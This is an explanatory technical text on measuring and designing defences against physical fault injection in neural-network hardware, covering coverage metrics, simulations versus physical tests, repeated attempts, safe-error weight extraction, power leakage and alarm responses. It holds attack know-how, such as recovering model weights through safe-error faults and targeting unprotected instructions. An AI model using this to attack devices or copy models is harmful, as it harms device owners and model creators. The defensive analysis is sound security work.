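Suppose researchers inject 1000 faults into a protected network. 600 have no effect, 100 crash the program and 270 raise an alarm. The other 30 cause silent data corruption, and 6 of these also change the chosen class. If every alarm stopped an error that would have reached the output, the researchers could publish any of these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
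| --- | --- | --- |
| Detections per injection | 270/1000 | 27% |
| Detections per effective fault, without crashes | 270/300 | 90% |
| Detections per effective fault, with crashes counted as detections | 370/400 | 92.5% |
| Injections without silent data corruption | 970/1000 | 97% |
| Injections without a wrong prediction | 994/1000 | 99.4% |

In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, the protected memory copy raised an alarm on 21.4 per cent of injections. No effective fault went undetected in that test, so the remaining injections caused no effective fault.

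Crashes can distort a comparison between networks. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, pulses during inference changed the accuracy of VGG-11 in 89 of 256 trials (35 per cent) and of ResNet-50 in 86 (34 per cent). But the device failed in 103 VGG-11 trials and 48 ResNet-50 trials. Among the trials that finished, accuracy changed in 58 per cent for VGG-11 and 41 per cent for ResNet-50. The study therefore reports device failures alongside wrong predictions.

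The number of test pictures also affects the measured vulnerability. The same study counted a trial as unchanged if accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. With 64 pictures, a single changed prediction moves accuracy by 1.6 points, and no trial counted as unchanged, although the device was no more vulnerable than before.

Accuracy alone can also be misleading. When Gaine and colleagues attacked the filter loop with electromagnetic pulses, the board crashed at two of the filters, causing sharp drops in measured accuracy. Other pulses caused no fault, so the measured accuracy was a few points higher than in the simulation.

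### Why longer programs suffer more random faults

Most software defences make a program run longer, which gives random faults more time to occur. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) demonstrates the problem with a tiny program that prints "Hi". The program runs for 8 clock cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so a bit can flip at 8 × 16 = 128 combinations of time and place. Flips at 48 of these spoil the output. The program's coverage, the share of faults that do no harm, is therefore 62.5 per cent.

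They then add four instructions that do nothing. There are now 12 × 16 = 192 combinations, of which 48 are still harmful, so coverage rises to 75 per cent even though the program is no safer than before.

Coverage can also mislead with real defences. Schirmeier and colleagues added checksums and duplicated data to two operating-system test programs, which helped one and harmed the other.

| | BIN_SEM2 | SYNC2 |
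| --- | --- | --- |
| Running time with protection | Almost unchanged | 32 times as long |
| Coverage without protection | 87.97% | 87.07% |
| Coverage with protection | 99.99% | 98.76% |
| Harmful combinations without protection | 508 billion | 86 million |
| Harmful combinations with protection | 315 million | 502 million |

Coverage improved in both programs. The protection really did work for BIN_SEM2, which has about 1600 times fewer harmful combinations with it, but the protected version of SYNC2 would fail almost six times as often as the original. Schirmeier and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the number of harmful combinations. If researchers test only a sample, they can estimate the ratio of the two failure rates as

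r = (w₁ × F₁/N₁) / (w₀ × F₀/N₀)

where w is the total number of combinations, F the number of failures and N the number of trials. The index 1 stands for the protected program and 0 for the original. The protection helps if r is less than 1.

Sharif and colleagues use a simpler form of this ratio as their correction, multiplying the share of corrupted runs by the relative running time. They flip bits only in registers, and protection doesn't change the number of registers in the processor, so only the running time changes.

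The table applies this to their anomaly detector. The numbers of corrupted runs are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates.

| | Older methods | Sharif and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted runs out of 200,000 | 171 | 352 |
| Uncorrected rate | 0.085% | 0.176% |
| Relative running time | 2.358 | 1.105 |
| Corrected rate | 0.201% | 0.195% |

The correction makes the two almost equal, whereas the older methods would otherwise seem twice as good. It is slightly rough because Sharif and colleagues measure running time in instructions, and some instructions take longer than others. It also doesn't apply to an adversary who injects one fault per inference, since a longer program doesn't make that adversary inject more.

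A common shortcut in simulations can introduce another error. A bit flip in memory does the same damage at any moment between a write and the next read, so researchers can simulate one flip for the whole interval, but they must then weight the result by the interval's length. In an example by Schirmeier and colleagues with 108 combinations of bit and moment, 4 of 8 simulated flips do harm, which suggests 50 per cent coverage. Each of those 4 represents 7 combinations, however, so the true coverage is 1 − 28/108, or 74 per cent. The intervals vary widely in a neural network, because a weight can sit in memory for millions of cycles while a partial sum stays in a register for only a few.

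### Simulations and physical tests

A simulation includes only the effects that researchers build into it. In Gaine and colleagues' ReLU test, electromagnetic pulses lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points more than simulated instruction skips did, because the pulses also turned some positive values into zeros. A defence that passes a simulation of skipped instructions may still fail against a pulse that also changes data.

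Simulations can also exaggerate the danger. Liu and colleagues tested Lazart, a tool that looks for places where a fault could change a program's path, on a routine that checks a PIN. They changed the routine's two return values to 10101010 and 01010101 so that a single flipped bit could not turn "wrong PIN" into "correct PIN", but Lazart still marked the return value as vulnerable. In their survey, 11 of 13 methods for finding vulnerabilities flagged too many places to be of much use to programmers. Lazart's warning may be partly right, though, because the electromagnetic pulses that Breier and colleagues applied to a memory chip changed many bits at once.

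Physical tests reveal effects that nobody thought to simulate, but they cover much less of the program than a simulation, which can skip every instruction in turn. Gaine and colleagues tried the laser on only the first of the 32 filters because aiming at the others was very difficult. The experiments on the Neural Compute Stick used one device, and another might respond differently. Designers need simulations to find gaps in a defence and physical tests to check whether the simulated faults are realistic.

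### Repeated attempts

Detecting 99.9 per cent of effective faults is an excellent result if faults are random. Mueller-Gritschneder, Kappes and Geier assume one memory error every 170 hours. At that rate, a device would miss about one error every 19 years, even if every error affected the output.

An adversary can cause thousands of faults in a day. If each attempt has a probability q of producing a wrong output without an alarm, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

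1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table shows this chance for a defence that misses 0.1 per cent of effective faults.

| Attempts | Every attempt causes an effective fault (q = 0.1%) | One attempt in five does (q = 0.02%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 1000 | 63.2% | 18.1% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 86.5% |

Liu and colleagues point out that the average time an attack takes to succeed matters more than its success rate. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time and allows 10 attempts a minute takes 10 minutes on average, while one that works 0.1 per cent of the time but allows 1000 attempts a minute takes one minute.

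The formula still overstates the protection if the adversary can choose which instruction to fault. A detection rate of 99.9 per cent may mean that a defence covers 999 instructions out of 1000. A random fault rarely hits the remaining one, but an adversary who knows where it is and can skip it one time in three needs only three attempts on average. A list of the unprotected instructions is therefore more useful than a percentage for judging a defence against deliberate faults.

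One objection is that researchers often have help that a real attacker wouldn't. Gaine and colleagues had the full source code and added instructions that made the device signal when to inject the fault. The LATCH paper similarly criticises earlier clock-glitch work for assuming access to the hardware design.

The objection is reasonable for attacks that must hit one particular instruction. Gaine and colleagues think an attacker could replace the timing signal, but left this for later work. Precise timing matters less for faults in stored data. On the Neural Compute Stick, the researchers could control the timing only to within milliseconds, yet pulses at the sensitive spot still caused many lasting collapses. Finding that spot took about 16,000 trials.

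This kind of help mainly saves the attacker time. It makes sense to keep it when testing a defence, because an attacker who works out the timing on one device can probably reuse it on others of the same model.

### Safe-error attacks

An alarm can reveal secret data even when it stops every wrong output. In a safe-error attack, the adversary learns a secret bit by observing whether a fault changes anything. For example, a fault that sets a bit to 1 has no effect if the bit was already 1, but if the bit was 0, it changes and the output may be wrong.

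The table applies this to the top bit of two weights in the example neuron, whose correct output is 50. In the last column, the program computes the neuron twice and the fault affects only one run.

| Weight | Top bit | Weight after the fault | Output without protection | Double execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | −78 | 0 | Alarm |
| −30 | 1 | −30 | 50 | No alarm |

In both columns, the adversary learns the sign of the weight. The comparison blocks the wrong output, but it raises an alarm only for effective faults, so the alarm reveals the same information as the wrong output would.

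Liu and colleagues also describe "infective" countermeasures, which scramble a faulty result so that an attacker can't learn anything from its value. This doesn't stop a safe-error attack, because the attacker only needs to know whether the result changed.

Safe-error attacks come from cryptography, where the secret is a key. *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) applies them to 8-bit networks for 32-bit microcontrollers. The adversary wants to copy a network and knows its structure but not its weights. The adversary can run the network as often as needed, see its scores and use a small part of the training data.

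In simulations, about 1500 specially prepared inputs were enough to recover at least 90 per cent of the weights' top bits. These bits narrow the range of possible values for each weight, which makes it easier to train a copy of the network. A copy trained this way on only 8 per cent of the training data was nearly as accurate as the original.

The inputs have to be chosen carefully because a changed weight may not affect the network's output. For example, the change has no effect if the weight's input is zero, and rounding can remove small differences. Hector and colleagues found the attack much easier on networks that store their weights in 8 bits but calculate their scores at full precision.

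Some detectors could make the attack easier by removing this natural protection. A parity check on each loaded weight raises an alarm even if the weight's input is zero and the scores stay the same. If the alarm is visible from outside, the adversary would then need fewer inputs.

A majority vote over three runs hides the answer if the fault affects only one run, because the output is 50 for either weight. The program must always do all three runs, because doing the third only after a disagreement would cause a delay that reveals the disagreement. But a vote gives weaker protection than a comparison if an adversary repeats the same fault. A designer may therefore have to choose between keeping the weights secret and preventing wrong predictions. If the weights are already public, only the predictions need protection.

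### Power leakage from duplicated instructions

Duplicating instructions can help an adversary learn secrets even without a fault. A processor's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it handles, so an adversary who measures it over many runs can work out secret values. Each measurement contains noise, but a duplicated instruction gives two measurements of the same value per run. If their noise is independent, averaging them halves the noise variance, so the adversary needs about half as many runs.

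Cojocar, Papagiannopoulos and Timmers (2017), in *Instruction Duplication*, showed in theory and in practice that duplicated instructions leak more information in this way. They also tested duplication against fault attacks and concluded that it doesn't provide strong protection in practice. This is consistent with the proof by Moro and colleagues, which covers only a single skipped instruction, since real faults can do more than that.

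One such fault is a skipped fetch that removes both copies of a short instruction. Attackers can instead target each copy with a separate glitch, but Fox-IT's *Software based fault injection countermeasures* says this can give less consistent results when the copies are adjacent. A processor works on several neighbouring instructions at once, so the two glitches can interfere with each other.

The values at risk in a neural network include the weights. Randomised repetition changes the activations from run to run but loads the same weights each time. Two randomised runs take four passes through the weights, so an adversary could measure the loading of each weight four times.

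### Responses to an alarm

The table compares four ways in which a device can respond to a detected fault.

| Response | After a random fault | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt until someone restarts it | No wrong output, but no service | One detected fault stops the device |
| Recompute | Correct result after a delay, unless the error is persistent | Repeated faults keep the device busy, and the delay reveals that a fault had an effect |
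| Return a safe default | A cautious answer and continued service | The adversary can force the default answer |
| Count alarms and lock | Normal service until the limit | The adversary gets few attempts but can lock out the owner |

Halting whenever a fault is detected makes it easy for an attacker to deny service. If a device needs a minute to restart, one detected fault a minute keeps it out of use. Without the defence, many of those faults might not have changed a prediction.

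Breier and colleagues note that an attacker can usually deny service more simply, for example by cutting the power. This is true of an attacker with physical access to the device, but a Rowhammer attacker on a shared server may have no access to the power supply. BitShield, the defence for compiled networks, deliberately crashes the program when its code checksum is wrong, which would let such an attacker stop the program with one flipped bit.

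Recomputing avoids an unnecessary stop after a transient fault. If the check fails again, the cause may be persistent. The program can then reload the weights and code, and halt only if that doesn't help. A device that has stopped responding needs a full restart. On the Neural Compute Stick, switching the power off and on worked in every such case.

The safe default depends on the task. A door lock can refuse entry, while a machine monitor can report a possible defect. Either default can still cause harm if an adversary can trigger it at will, because the lock would keep out authorised people and operators might start to ignore the monitor.

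Locking a device after a set number of alarms limits repeated attempts. If a defence detects 99.9 per cent of effective faults and the device locks at the third alarm, the adversary's chance of ever succeeding is 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3 per cent. The lock also limits safe-error attacks. If half the secret bits are 0 and the detector catches every change, an adversary learns about six bits on average by the third alarm, which is very little compared with the almost 71,000 weights in the clothing classifier from the earlier sections. The lock doesn't help against an adversary who can target an unprotected instruction without causing alarms.

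The counter needs protection too. In Liu and colleagues' example PIN routine, it is an ordinary variable that starts at three and goes down after a wrong digit. A restart would reset it to three, and a fault that skips the subtraction would give the attacker an extra attempt.

A safer program keeps the counter in permanent memory, records a failed attempt before each inference and cancels it only after all the checks have passed. Cutting the power during an attack then uses up an attempt. This requires two writes to permanent memory per inference, and flash memory wears out with repeated writing, so the method suits a door lock that runs a few dozen times a day better than a camera that classifies ten pictures a second. The owner also needs a secure way to unlock the device, because otherwise three detected faults would disable it for good.
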